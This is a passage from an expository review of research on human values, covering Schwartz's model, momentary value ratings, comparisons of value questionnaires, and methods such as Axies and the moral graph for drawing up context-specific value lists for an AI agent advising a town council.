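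### Values sampled in daily life

Researchers can question people while they are in a context instead of naming one for them to imagine. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) did this with 374 people in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*. Participants first filled in a version of Schwartz's questionnaire. For the next week, their phones prompted them seven times a day to write down what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and to rate how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it. This produced 13,873 reports, about 37 per person.

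The order of the values in these reports differed substantially from their order in the questionnaire, and the researchers concluded that how important a value is at a given moment depends more on the situation than on the person's general priorities. Skimina (2020) adds in her doctoral dissertation, *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, that the ratings varied more within persons than between them. For example, if one student's rating of achievement ranges from 1 at dinner to 6 in an exam, and another's ranges from 2 to 6, knowing what the student is doing would help more in predicting the next rating than knowing which student it is.

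This is weaker evidence against general questionnaires than it seems. The dissertation compares the typical order of values in the two kinds of rating, and a change in the typical order does not show how many individuals reversed their own. More important, a rating of how much a value mattered during an activity depends both on how much the person cares about the value and on whether the activity had anything to do with it. Participants gave high ratings to personal security while travelling in a vehicle, to achievement while learning and to hedonism during leisure. A woman who thinks about safety in a car and about pleasure at a party may have had the same priorities all day. An agent would be wrong to infer from the party that she would accept a more dangerous car for a more enjoyable drive.

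*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *value traits*, a person's general priorities, from *value states*, the importance that values have for her in a single act. Someone who values benevolence highly does not always act benevolently, but she is more sensitive to occasions for it. On this account, Schwartz can be right that priorities belong to the person even if the values behind her behaviour change from hour to hour. The account is plausible, but it makes the claim that priorities are stable harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any change to the state rather than the trait. A better test would compare different contexts in which the same two values are at stake and check whether the person favours the same one each time.

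The relations between values seem to be more stable than their order of importance. In the 2018 study, momentary ratings reproduced Schwartz's circle for activities people had chosen, but not for those they hadn't. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, repeated both the questionnaire and the week of prompts three times at intervals of five to seven weeks, with 449 people at first and 218 at the end. The structure was stable over time and partly fitted Schwartz's model, both between people and within them. An agent may therefore have some reason to expect that a person focused on achievement at the moment isn't also attending to benevolence, but it can't tell which of the two will matter to her tomorrow.

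### What naming a context does to the answers

Asking a pupil to rate ambition "as a student" hints that being a student should affect his answer. He may exaggerate the contrast with his answers about home because he assumes the researchers want one. He may also report what his school expects of him rather than what he cares about himself. Daniel and colleagues put each context on a separate page and varied the order, which should reduce direct comparison between answers but can't remove the hint in the wording. Researchers could estimate the hint's effect by randomly assigning people to questionnaires that either name a context or don't, and having both groups answer in a place where the context is obvious, such as a classroom or home.

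The meaning of an item may also change with the context. Being creative as a student might mean writing an unusual essay, while being creative as an Israeli might mean founding a company. A pupil who rates the first high and the second low may not have changed his mind about creativity. The correlations do not distinguish a change of meaning from a change of priority, but an agent would need a new definition of the value in the first case and a new weight in the second.

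The samples are also young. As Daniel and colleagues point out, adolescents are still working out what they value, and they may be less consistent than their parents. In the 2018 study, the average age was about 24, and 79% of participants were women. The contexts in the questionnaires are roles and settings in a person's life. None of these studies asked people to rate the same values for energy policy and then for policing, so the findings apply only indirectly to an agent that works with a town council on different subjects.

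### What an agent that serves one person needs

An agent that serves one person mostly needs ipsative consistency. When Cleo has to choose between revising for an exam and helping a friend, the agent has to know whether she puts achievement above benevolence in this context, not whether she values achievement more than Ada does. Only the values at stake matter. Schwartz's ten values form 45 pairs, and a person's order could change in most of them without affecting a choice between security and self-direction. Researchers could usefully report, for each pair, how many people keep the same order from one context to the next, so that an agent would know which answers it could reuse.

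Differential consistency can still help if the agent also knows how people in general answer in the new context. In the first example, Cleo is one point above average on both values at home. If the agent knows that the averages at school are 5 for achievement and 2 for benevolence, it could work out that she will rate them 6 and 3 there, and so get her new order right without asking. But this prediction is exact only because the correlations in the example are perfect. At 0.55, a typical figure for the German pupils, the agent's error would usually be only about 16% smaller than if it ignored Cleo's answers at home and assumed she was average, so it would mostly be attributing to her the priorities of students in general.

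Even a stable order of priorities may not be enough to guide an agent. Someone can rank achievement first by a narrow margin at home and a wide one at work, and so be willing to give up an evening's study for a friend but not a promotion. An agent weighing a large gain in one value against a small loss in another needs to know the size of the gap between them, which probably changes with context more easily than the order does. Such an agent should treat the general questionnaire as a first guess and ask again about the two or three values that the decision would trade against each other.

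## Questionnaire studies of which value model predicts behaviour

Several general questionnaires could supply an agent's first guess about a person's values, and the obvious choice is the one that best predicts behaviour. Psychologists have rarely compared them on this. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) point out in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* that the developers of new models have explained the theoretical advantages of their approach without testing whether it predicts behaviour better than earlier ones.

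### The rivals to Schwartz's model

| Model | What it measures | What it lacks beside Schwartz's |
|---|---|---|
| Study of Values, from Eduard Spranger's six types of person | Interest in knowledge, usefulness, beauty, other people, power and religion | Any counterpart to security or pleasure |
| Milton Rokeach's values | 36 values, which respondents rank as guiding principles | A theory of how the values relate to one another |
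| Ronald Inglehart's postmaterialism | One scale, running from physical and economic security to freedom and self-expression | Benevolence and power |
| Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions | Six differences between national cultures, such as individualism against collectivism | The priorities of individuals, since Hofstede held that the dimensions exist only between countries |
| Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory | 18 values in six groups, arranged by the needs they express and the goals they guide | An explicit value of self-direction |
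| Social value orientation | How people divide points between themselves and a stranger | Security and tradition |

Schwartz's model also has gaps. Unlike Spranger's and Gouveia's, it does not separate beauty or knowledge from other values. A resident who would miss the view from her window might recognise her concern more easily in "beauty" than in "preservation of the natural environment". Still, Schwartz's model is arguably the most comprehensive of these models, which would make it more likely to include whichever value matters for a given act.

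### A comparison of seven questionnaires

Hanel and his colleagues gave 271 psychology students at Cardiff University seven questionnaires, one for Schwartz's 19 values and one for each model in the table. They could use only three. Hofstede's questionnaire and the Study of Values were too unreliable, with reliabilities of at most 0.29 and 0.26, and the two parts of Inglehart's correlated at only 0.36. The researchers also dropped Rokeach's because its values were too closely related for a regression to separate their effects.

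The study therefore cannot show how well those four models predict behaviour. Hofstede's model was especially unlikely to predict it well, because the researchers used a version designed to compare countries even though a version for individuals existed.

The students reported how often they had done 20 helpful things, such as giving money to charity, and 12 environmentally friendly ones, such as turning off unused lights. They also answered 12 questions about their recent mental health, which is not a behaviour. The researchers excluded people with missing data or no clear social value orientation, which left 236 students, 212 of them women.

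They used *hierarchical regression*. A regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other measurements, here the students' value scores, and its R² is the share of the differences between people (the variance) that the prediction accounts for. In a hierarchical regression, researchers enter one set of predictors, note R², and then add another set:

gain from *B* = R² with *A* and *B* − R² with *A* alone

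If adding Gouveia's values to a regression that already includes Schwartz's raises R², Gouveia's values contain some information about behaviour that Schwartz's lack. Reversing the order tests whether the same is true of Schwartz's values.

A model with more values has an unfair advantage in this contest. With 236 people, 19 predictors that had nothing to do with the outcome would still seem to explain about 8% of its variance on average, by fitting accidents of the sample. The researchers therefore used an adjusted figure:

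adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of people and *k* is the number of predictors. For Schwartz's 19 values, an R² of 21% would become an adjusted R² of 14%. The table gives the adjusted figures.

| Outcome | Schwartz's 19 values | Gouveia's six groups | Social value orientation | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful behaviour | 14% | 6% | Under 1% | 15% |
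| Environmental behaviour | 23% | 8% | 2% | 25% |
| Mental health | 16% | 3% | Under 1% | 17% |

Schwartz's values predicted every outcome best. They also improved the prediction significantly when added last, whereas neither rival model did so when added after Schwartz's. For environmental behaviour, adding Schwartz's values to Gouveia's raised the figure from 8% to 24%, while adding Gouveia's to Schwartz's raised it only from 23% to 24%. In a further analysis limited to the values that had correlated significantly with each outcome, the two rivals did add a little for environmental behaviour. Using the same data to choose the predictors and test them makes such small gains look more certain than they are.

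Even the best-performing model would improve an agent's predictions only modestly. If it explains 23% of the variance, the agent's typical error is about 12% smaller than if it assumed that everyone was average. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because the agent would have to apply weights estimated from 236 students to people outside the sample.

Most of the 19 values' power to predict environmental behaviour seems to have come from one of them, universalism–nature. It correlated with the behaviour at 0.48, which alone corresponds to 23% of the variance, while the two other parts of universalism correlated with it at 0.22. An agent that had measured universalism as a single value would have mixed the more predictive answers with less predictive ones. The result suggests that a general list of values predicts behaviour best when one of the values concerns that behaviour.

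The researchers expected social value orientation to predict helpfulness best, since dividing points generously is itself a kind of help, but it predicted nothing. They note that the task never lets participants give the other person more than they keep. People who valued dominance over others were somewhat more likely to have helped a stranger push a car, perhaps because helping can raise a person's standing. Concern for one's public image was the best single predictor of mental health. The paper is inconsistent about what this means. High scores on its scale indicate poor mental health, but the discussion explains the link as if such concern went with good mental health.

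### Comparisons with Inglehart's measure

Two other comparisons disagree about Inglehart's measure of values. Hanel and colleagues report that Datler, Jagodzinski and Schmidt (2013) compared it with Schwartz's ten values. Inglehart's measure was less reliable and less valid, but it more consistently predicted outcomes such as openness to immigration, church attendance and life satisfaction.

By contrast, Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012) favour Schwartz's model in *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*. They measured five moral and social attitudes among 762 members of a German online panel, whose average age was 37. They included both Inglehart's measure and Christian Welzel's extension of it, a scale of "self-expression values" that combines views on sexual morality and abortion, raising children, and gender equality.

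The researchers predicted each attitude from background variables such as age, education, religiosity and political position, then added the values. The result was clearest for hostility to foreigners. Background variables explained 31% of the variance, adding either Inglehart's or Welzel's measure raised this to 35%, and adding Schwartz's values raised it to 58%. Schwartz's values also explained the most variance in attitudes to unfaithfulness, and they tied with Welzel's at 35% for casual sex and prostitution. Welzel's did best on euthanasia and other end-of-life questions, with 29% against 25%. Inglehart's original measure added almost nothing except for hostility to foreigners.

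Part of Schwartz's lead may come from the statistical method. The researchers estimated Schwartz's values as underlying quantities, separate from the noise in individual answers, but used raw scores, which include that noise, for the two rival scales. This probably made the rivals look weaker than they are, though it can hardly explain a gap as wide as the one on foreigners. But the background variables may have hidden some of the predictive power of Schwartz's values. Religious people tend to value conservation, so controlling for religiosity leaves less for conservation to explain. Beckers and colleagues suspect this happened with the end-of-life questions.

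### Why the rankings differ

It may seem odd that a less reliable measure could predict better, as Datler and his colleagues found. Noise does weaken a correlation. If the outcome itself contains no noise, the relation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

But a noisy measure can predict an outcome better than a reliable one if the value it measures is more relevant. Suppose attitudes to immigration have a true correlation of 0.6 with one value and 0.4 with another. If the reliability of the first measure is 0.5 and that of the second is 0.9, the observed correlations will be 0.42 and 0.38. The noisier measure predicts slightly better, and a more reliable questionnaire for the same value would widen the gap.

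The studies also compared different things. Hanel and colleagues tested 19 separate values against reports of behaviour, Beckers and colleagues tested three of Schwartz's four broad groups of values against attitudes, and Datler and colleagues tested Schwartz's original ten values. "More consistent" is also a different standard from "explains more", because a single scale might correlate modestly with every outcome while a model with many values correlates strongly with some outcomes and not at all with others. Lima (2012), whom Hanel and colleagues cite, found slightly stronger correlations with reported behaviour for Gouveia's values than for Schwartz's.

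The evidence gives Schwartz's model a modest lead over rival models of general values, mostly because it includes more values, but it doesn't support one ranking for every purpose. An agent might do better with Welzel's scale when asked about euthanasia, or with a measure that none of these researchers tried when asked about a ridge.

### Measures as specific as the behaviour

Attitude researchers expect a measure to predict behaviour best when it is as specific as the behaviour, a principle they call compatibility. Someone's general concern for nature should predict how environmentally friendly her habits are overall, and her view of a proposed local wind farm should predict how she votes on it. Swapping the two measures would weaken both predictions.

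Any single act depends on much besides values, such as its cost, the weather and who is watching. Over many acts these influences tend to cancel out. If concern for nature correlates at only 0.2 with each of 12 green habits, and the habits correlate at 0.2 with one another, concern for nature will correlate at about 0.39 with the average of all 12. The Cardiff study used such averages, which general values predict better than single acts. A council usually wants to know about one decision, which general values should predict less well.

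In *Does morality predict aggressive driving?*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2020) compared people's self-reported aggressive driving with their scores on the five general values of moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found few links, and those were rather weak. One might have expected care to matter more, since aggressive driving can kill.

The researchers had predicted this by breaking a moral decision into four stages. Before care can stop a driver from tailgating, she has to notice that she is endangering someone, judge that she ought to drop back, intend to do so although she is late, and then do it. If she gets through each stage four times in five, care will affect her driving on only about 41% of occasions, even though she values it just as much on the others.

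The same value can also support opposite acts, as security did with the wind farm and the gas plant. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (2022), van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus give the example of care, which might lead one person to speed while driving a mother to hospital and another to keep to the limit. In earlier studies relating general moral values to specific acts, they found correlations of no more than 0.2 to 0.3, which means the values explained about 4% to 9% of the variance.

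Moral views about a particular way of driving have been better predictors. *The Relationship between Norms and Risky Driving Behavior*, a systematic review, lists seven studies of "moral norms", meaning a person's own sense that an act is right or wrong. Among 1,403 traffic offenders in England, a stronger norm went with less speeding afterwards, with a correlation of −0.48. For using a phone at the wheel, the correlation among young Australian drivers was −0.52, or 27% of the variance. The weakest association in the review was 0.16, for the intention not to drink and drive.

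This fits the principle, but it is weak evidence for context-specific values. The studies surveyed different drivers, with different questions about different acts, so the specificity of the measure is only one possible reason for the gap. Also, a conviction that texting while driving is wrong is closer to an attitude than to a value, because it concerns a single kind of act. The corresponding value would be something like road safety, which people could also apply to speed bumps, eyesight tests and junction design.

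### General and specific values on the same outcome

A proper test has to measure general and specific values in the same people and use both to predict the same behaviour. The driving study did not do this because it had no measure of driving-specific values. The 2022 paper made this comparison for meat consumption. Members of a Dutch panel answered six general questions from the moral foundations questionnaire and six versions of those questions about animals. They also reported on how many of the past 28 days they had eaten chicken, and how often they ate meat substitutes. The comparison included 2,379 people.

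The animal-specific values were "somewhat stronger" predictors than the general ones. Van den Berg and colleagues mention an earlier study of climate-friendly shopping that also found somewhat larger effects when the values were about the climate. The compatibility principle predicts this direction, but the improvement is modest given the work of writing a new questionnaire for every subject.

The order of the surveys also leaves the causes unclear. The panel answered questions about meat in October 2012 and about values in November, so the answers about values could not forecast the eating habits already reported. Some people may have adjusted their views to fit their diets. Someone who eats chicken twice a week has a motive to decide that animal suffering matters little, and this motive would affect her answers about animals much more than her answers about suffering in general. The researchers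 point out that people revise their values to justify what they already do.

Psychologists have adapted general values to work more than to any other context. A typical work value applies one of Schwartz's values to life in an organisation, so that self-direction becomes freedom to decide how to do one's job. In a German online survey from 2023, 853 employees rated 77 statements covering 11 such values. The researchers used an algorithm to select three statements for each value. The employees also answered a short general questionnaire that measured Schwartz's four broad groups of values, and rated how well their own values matched their employer's.

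The regressions predicting that last rating started with one of the broad value groups, along with age, gender and years in the job. Adding the two or three corresponding work values raised the explained variance by 10 to 18 percentage points. The coefficient for the broad group then dropped close to zero. For conservation, for example, it fell from 0.36 to 0.04.

These gains are larger than those the Dutch researchers described, but the comparison favoured the specific values. Each regression compared several specific scores with one broad score, and none included all four general groups together, let alone the 19 narrower values. A more detailed general questionnaire might have narrowed the gap. The outcome was also a feeling about one's employer, so the gains do not show that work values would predict who resigns, helps a colleague or reports a safety fault.

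*Unifying work values* (2025), a theoretical article with no new data, takes the translation further and calls for others to test its model. For example, it splits hedonism into taking pleasure in one's work and having a job that leaves room for the rest of life, and it moves hedonism to a new place in the circle, beside good relations with colleagues. If that is right, an agent could not assume that values stay in the same positions relative to each other when somebody rewrites them for a new context. The article also warns that combining older questionnaires can repeat their omissions. It cites research suggesting that work-value studies have neglected the social side of work, possibly because of a gender bias. A list made for one context can therefore leave out people's concerns, as a general list can.

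The Dutch and German studies are the only ones here that compare general and specific values on the same outcome, and both favour the specific measures. But the researchers produced those measures by rewording general values. They did not use the Axies approach of asking people, in this case meat-eaters or employees, to say in their own words what was at stake. The results are therefore more direct evidence for interpreting general values in each context than for building a list of values from scratch.

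### When a measure restates the behaviour

One objection applies to all such findings. A specific measure may predict well only because it nearly restates the choice it is meant to predict. If an agent asks residents how much they value "keeping the ridge free of turbines", their answers will predict their votes on the turbines almost perfectly, but the council could have learned as much by asking how they meant to vote.

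In the German survey, the work values may overlap with the outcome they were used to predict. The largest gain, 18 points, came from a set of work values that included carrying on the traditions of one's organisation and working in a team that supports its policies. People who want to carry on their employer's traditions have probably already decided that they share its values, which is nearly what the outcome measured. Moral norms about texting while driving may overlap with their outcome in the same way.

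General measures of values can also overlap with the outcomes they are used to predict. Hanel and his colleagues suspect that Schwartz's questionnaire did well in Cardiff partly because its wording is closer to the outcomes. It describes people by what is important to them, often in terms of what they do, and "caring for nature" is close to turning off the lights. Welzel's scale includes a question on whether homosexuality can be justified, so Beckers and his colleagues did not use the scale to predict attitudes to gay sex. They also checked whether its question about abortion explained why it predicted attitudes to euthanasia well, but removing the question made almost no difference. They consider the abstract wording of Schwartz's items an advantage because it keeps the values separate from the attitudes that researchers want to explain.

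Vague descriptions of behaviour cause a similar problem. Van den Berg and colleagues contrast "donating to charity" with "I try to help others". Someone who rates benevolence highly and agrees that she tries to help others has described how she sees herself in both answers. A correlation between such answers may be weak evidence that people who value benevolence give more money or time. Some of the evidence for general values could be inflated in this way.

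The objection does not refute context-specific values, but it does mean that a high correlation is not enough to support them. Landscape preservation is broader than opposition to turbines, so a fair test would measure this value before the council published its plans, then check whether it predicted residents' choices among several plans, including some without turbines. The value should also improve the agent's predictions after the agent has accounted for each resident's opinion of turbines. Records of what people did, such as votes, objections lodged or money paid for a greener tariff, would be better outcomes to predict than more answers to the same questionnaire.

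## How a value list for one context is drawn from people's opinions

Before an agent can ask residents how much they value landscape preservation, someone has to work out that it belongs on the list of values. Schwartz's list doesn't include it, and a list that council staff write themselves may only repeat what they already think. Another option is to look for the values behind what people have said about the decision. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a step-by-step procedure for small groups of annotators.

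In Axies (from the Greek word for values), annotators read people's opinions on a topic such as energy policy and ask which value might have led someone to write each one. This is easier than asking directly which values matter in energy policy, a hard question even for people who study values. Each annotator first draws up a list alone, and then they merge their lists. Each value in the final list has a name, some keywords and a *defining goal*, a sentence about what a person who holds the value wants in this context.

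### Two Dutch consultations

The opinions came from two public consultations in the Netherlands in spring 2020. Participants saw a fixed set of policy options with information about their effects, and recommended a combination within the government's constraints. They could also explain their choices, and each explanation became one opinion in the collection, or *corpus*. For example, one participant who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that loneliness and isolation killed more people than the virus. Another wanted to lift all restrictions for people who were immune, on the grounds that somebody had to keep the economy going.

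The first consultation ran from 29 April to 6 May, during a partial lockdown, and asked which Covid-19 measures the government should relax. It supplied 59,461 opinions. The second asked residents of Súdwest-Fryslân about future energy policy, as the municipality was planning its move to renewable energy. It supplied 3,221 opinions.

Some annotators could not read Dutch, so the researchers used software to translate everything into English. The translation may have lost some meaning. For example, the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, roughly the pleasure of being comfortable in company, has no exact English equivalent, and a poor translation could change which value an annotator sees in a complaint about lockdown.

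### Turning opinions and values into vectors

The 59,461 opinions are too many for a person to read in an afternoon, and many make the same point, so Axies uses software to choose which ones to show. This requires a measure of how similar two texts are. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each opinion into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors pointing in similar directions. The *cosine distance* between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

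Values get vectors too. If value *v* has the name *n* and the keywords *k*₁ to *k*ₘ, and *M* stands for the vector that the model gives a text, then:

*M*(*v*) = [*M*(*n*) + *M*(*k*₁) + … + *M*(*k*ₘ)] / ‖*M*(*n*) + *M*(*k*₁) + … + *M*(*k*ₘ)‖

The software adds the vectors for the name and the keywords, then divides the sum by its length (the double bars mean length), so every value's vector has length 1. For example, if vectors had two numbers instead of 768, a name at (1, 0) and one keyword at (0, 1) would add up to (1, 1), which has a length of about 1.41. Dividing by that length gives the value the vector (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the name and the keyword. So when an annotator adds the keyword "loneliness" to the value "mental health", that value moves closer to the opinions about lonely people.

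### Choosing the next opinion

In the first phase, called exploration, each annotator sees one opinion at a time. She can add a value, change the name or keywords of one already on her list, or move on. When she adds a value, the software suggests five related words as keywords.

The software always shows the opinion that is farthest from everything seen so far, a strategy known as farthest-first traversal. "Everything" covers the opinions already shown to anyone in the group and the values on this annotator's own list. At the start every opinion has an infinite distance, so the software picks one at random. After each opinion, it updates the distance of every opinion *o* that remains:

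new distance of *o* = the smallest of (old distance of *o*, distance from *o* to the opinion just shown, distance from *o* to any value just added)

Suppose three opinions remain, with distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The software shows the third, which has the largest distance. It then compares each remaining opinion's old distance with its distance from the third, and keeps the smaller. If the first is 0.6 from the third and the second is 0.3 from it, their distances become 0.2 and 0.3, so the software shows the second next.

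The order can change if the annotator adds a value. Suppose the third opinion was about the view from the dyke, and she responds by adding landscape preservation, which is 0.4 from the first opinion and 0.1 from the second. The distances are now 0.2 and 0.1, so the first opinion comes next. The second was probably also about the landscape, a concern she has already recorded.

This method largely ignores how often people express a concern. Annotators would spend little time on ten thousand similar complaints about closed cafés, and a comment from a single tenant who wants control over her own heating has a fair chance of being read early if it differs from the others. This is a strength when drawing up a list, but it also means that the order in which values turn up, or the number of opinions behind them, is weak evidence of how much the population cares about them.

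Distance between texts is only a rough guide to distance between values. "Turbines would spoil the ridge for walkers" and "turbines would spoil the ridge for birds" express different values but probably have similar vectors, so once an annotator has read the first, the second will drop down the queue. Garbled and irrelevant comments may be far from everything else and so appear early. Liscio and colleagues left a comparison with annotators who work without the software for future work, so their study doesn't measure how much the software helps.

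Each annotator decides when to stop. A chart shows how far away each opinion was when the software selected it and whether she changed her list after reading it. A long run of opinions without a change suggests that the list is stable. She can also ask for opinions close to a particular value to help her improve a poor definition.

### Merging the lists

The second phase, consolidation, starts by pooling the individual lists. Three annotators with 11 values each would have 33 values and 528 possible pairs, too many to discuss one by one. The software therefore presents the two most similar values first. The group is most likely to merge those, and every merger removes many other pairs. The annotator who proposed each value explains it, calling up the opinions that prompted it if necessary. The group then merges the two values, rewords them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them unchanged.

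At the end, the annotators check the whole list against the features that Schwartz attributes to values, except the requirement that values apply across contexts. They write the defining goals only after this check, so that they don't waste effort on values they later remove.

Six researchers who worked on values tried the procedure in two groups of three, and each group drew up one list for each consultation. Exploration took a little over an hour per person on average and produced about 11 values per person for Covid-19 and 13 for energy. Consolidation took between 105 and 120 minutes. Each finished list therefore took about nine person-hours.

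| Consultation and group | Values on the final list |
|---|---|
| Covid-19, first group (11) | Well-being; safety; economic prosperity; being social; enjoyment; fairness; feasibility; nuclear family; autonomy; care; control |
| Covid-19, second group (9) | Mental health; safety and health; economic security; acceptance of misbehaviour; pleasure; conformity; equality; belonging to a group; autonomy |
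| Energy, first group (14) | Landscape preservation; sustainability; energy independence; planning for rainy days; regional benefits; community; representation; equal opportunities; distributional justice; distrust; guidance; support; innovation; effectiveness |
| Energy, second group (13) | Fairness; freedom; community; involvement; initiative; support; organisational leadership; local benefit; free market economy; nature and landscape; technological innovation; technical reliability; inevitability |

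Nine hours is little work for a council, but it is only enough time to read a small part of a large corpus. An annotator who spent 20 seconds on each opinion would read about 200 in just over an hour, and the group would read about 600. That would be nearly a fifth of the energy opinions but only 1% of those on Covid-19. The software would have to choose those opinions well for the other 99% to contain no new values.

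Many of the value names are as general as Schwartz's, and the defining goals do not always make them more specific. The keywords for mental health were loneliness, quality of life and stress, and its goal was to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being. The goal for economic prosperity was to be able to afford what one needs. Neither goal mentions the pandemic. Liscio defines a context-specific value as one that is both applicable and defined within its context, and these two seem to be applicable but not defined within theirs. Landscape preservation and energy independence fit the definition better because their names exclude most other subjects. The researchers had policy experts rate how useful each value would be for decisions in each context, and the experts mostly gave a value higher ratings for the context it came from.

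Other entries, such as feasibility and inevitability, are things people may well consider when choosing a policy but few cherish as ideals. The annotators also had to guess people's motives, because nobody went back to ask. For example, someone who wants nursing homes to reopen because loneliness kills might be thinking of mental health, family or safety.

### Interviews and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, avoid some of this guesswork by interviewing people. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. For example, if you are looking for a restaurant where you can catch up with an old friend, you want one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about for its own sake. Feasibility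 would probably not count as a value under this definition.

Five hundred Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, took part in the study. Each chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and one asked which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then asked the participant what the chatbot should consider in its answer. When participants replied with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked what good the rule protected, or asked about a time they had made a similar choice or a person they admired for choosing well. In the last two cases, it also asked what they or that person had paid attention to.

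GPT-4 used the answers to write a *values card*, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The cards distinguish between values that a single word can cover. Honesty, for instance, might mean matching one's claims to the evidence, taking care that the other person isn't misled, or speaking in a way that feels true to oneself, and each would get its own card. The software compared each new card with the existing ones and, if it found one with the same meaning, asked whether the participant would accept that card instead. This left 85 values, and 97% of participants ended up with a card.

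An interviewer can also distort people's answers. In a transcript the researchers published, a woman began by calling abortion murder and ended up with a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. GPT-4 asked again, and she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". GPT-4 then thanked her for submitting her value, but the transcript shows no revised card that includes her condition. The published card is a poor record of what she valued because it is more tolerant than she was, though some readers will think that an improvement.

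To decide which card a chatbot should use in a given context, such as advising someone in distress, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another in that context. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. In one story, someone who had lived by discipline discovered through a chat about astronomy that curiosity was a better route to achievement. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second and labelled it with the context. The resulting network, or *moral graph*, had 100 arrows.

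The researchers used PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages, to find the best value for each context. A value ranks high if people consider it wiser than other values that rank high. If one participant prefers *A* to *B* and another prefers *D* to *A*, the first vote also helps *D*, which would not happen in an ordinary count. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often in interviews with people who said they had had or considered an abortion, rose under PageRank as more votes came in but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method identifies experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand, though the result covers only one value on one question.

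The arrows are less trustworthy than the cards. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, as the researchers acknowledge, and they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Someone could easily write an equally plausible reverse story, about a person whose curiosity achieved nothing until she learned discipline. An agent would have more reason to trust an arrow if other participants had read that story and rejected it.

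A further test examined how specific the cards are to a context. Participants saw a mixture of cards from their own question and the other two, and chose those that would be wise to apply to their own. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues welcome this result because they want values that carry over to new situations. It is awkward for anyone hoping to draw up a context-specific list, because a card written for a question about a frightened girl seems to suit one about rioters' weapons just as well. But the software had selected cards that resembled the participant's own, so the cards from other questions were probably the ones most likely to fit.

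### Values that people notice when something goes wrong

In the most recent of the three studies, people named the values themselves. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, held four workshops of about three hours with 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities, who used language models as research assistants. In the two weeks beforehand, participants kept a diary of times when a model's response did not fit the situation. One asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked for advice on protecting distressed research participants and got a response suggesting that she was neglecting part of people's experience by not involving them in the middle of a mental health crisis.

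In the workshops, participants discussed what had happened, then why it mattered, and then the value at stake. The organisers gave them a definition of values and a few examples but no list to choose from, and encouraged them to stay close to their research and avoid broad terms such as fairness. Participants repeatedly named scientific integrity and the reliability of research and, less often, intellectual humility, consistency of method and the replicability of studies. But they also named sustainability, human care and respect, which they wanted to uphold well beyond their research.

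Some general values therefore appeared even though the organisers had steered people away from them. This suggests that a list for one context shouldn't exclude a value just because it also matters elsewhere. A researcher who worries about the energy language models use cares about sustainability in this decision as much as in any other. One group said it had to trade sustainability off against reliability, and an agent that knew only about research values would have considered reliability but not sustainability.

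Twelve people recruited through academic acquaintances cannot supply a complete list of values, and Arzberger and colleagues present the study as exploratory. Participants often struggled to name the value behind their annoyance at a response. The diary is also more likely to capture values that the model violated. If a model had always kept sensitive data private, participants would have had no reason to write about privacy, and it might be missing from the results even if they all cared about it. Public consultations have a similar bias, since residents tend to write about what the plans threaten.

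### Where one context ends and another begins

All three studies started after someone had chosen the context. In the Dutch consultations, public authorities had chosen the subject and the options. Klingefjord and his colleagues chose the three questions, though GPT-4 then described the contexts within them. Those descriptions matter because a chatbot guided by the moral graph would look up the best value for the context it infers. The same message from the girl could be labelled a request from a religious person or from a person in distress, and the two labels might lead to different cards.

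The town's agent also has to choose whether to treat the ridge, the town's energy policy or the whole province's energy policy as the context. If it chooses the ridge, it may have only a few dozen opinions and a list that nobody can reuse. If it chooses the province, opinions from flat, windy villages may obscure what makes the ridge different. The sensible boundary is where the relevant values change, but the agent doesn't know where that is until it has drawn up the lists.

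A context also includes a time. The Covid-19 opinions date from a single week in 2020, before anyone could get a vaccine. If a government used those lists a year later to decide who should be vaccinated first, it would be relying on opinions from people who had not yet had to think about that question.

The value list also depends on whose opinions are collected. The Covid-19 consultation was open to residents in general, and nurses might have stressed other values, such as not having to choose between patients. The corpus includes only residents who took part and chose to explain their views, and those views concern the options the government had offered. Annotators can find rare opinions through farthest-first traversal, but only if a participant wrote them down.

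An agent could check some of these boundaries by drawing up separate lists. If tenants' and homeowners' opinions, collected and annotated separately, yielded much the same values, the agent could reasonably treat the two groups as one context. If only the tenants' list contained control over heating, a combined list might have omitted it. The annotation would be affordable, at about nine hours a list. Collecting the tenants' opinions would probably cost the council more, since someone might have to go door to door.

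## The experiment that compared context-specific lists with Schwartz's list

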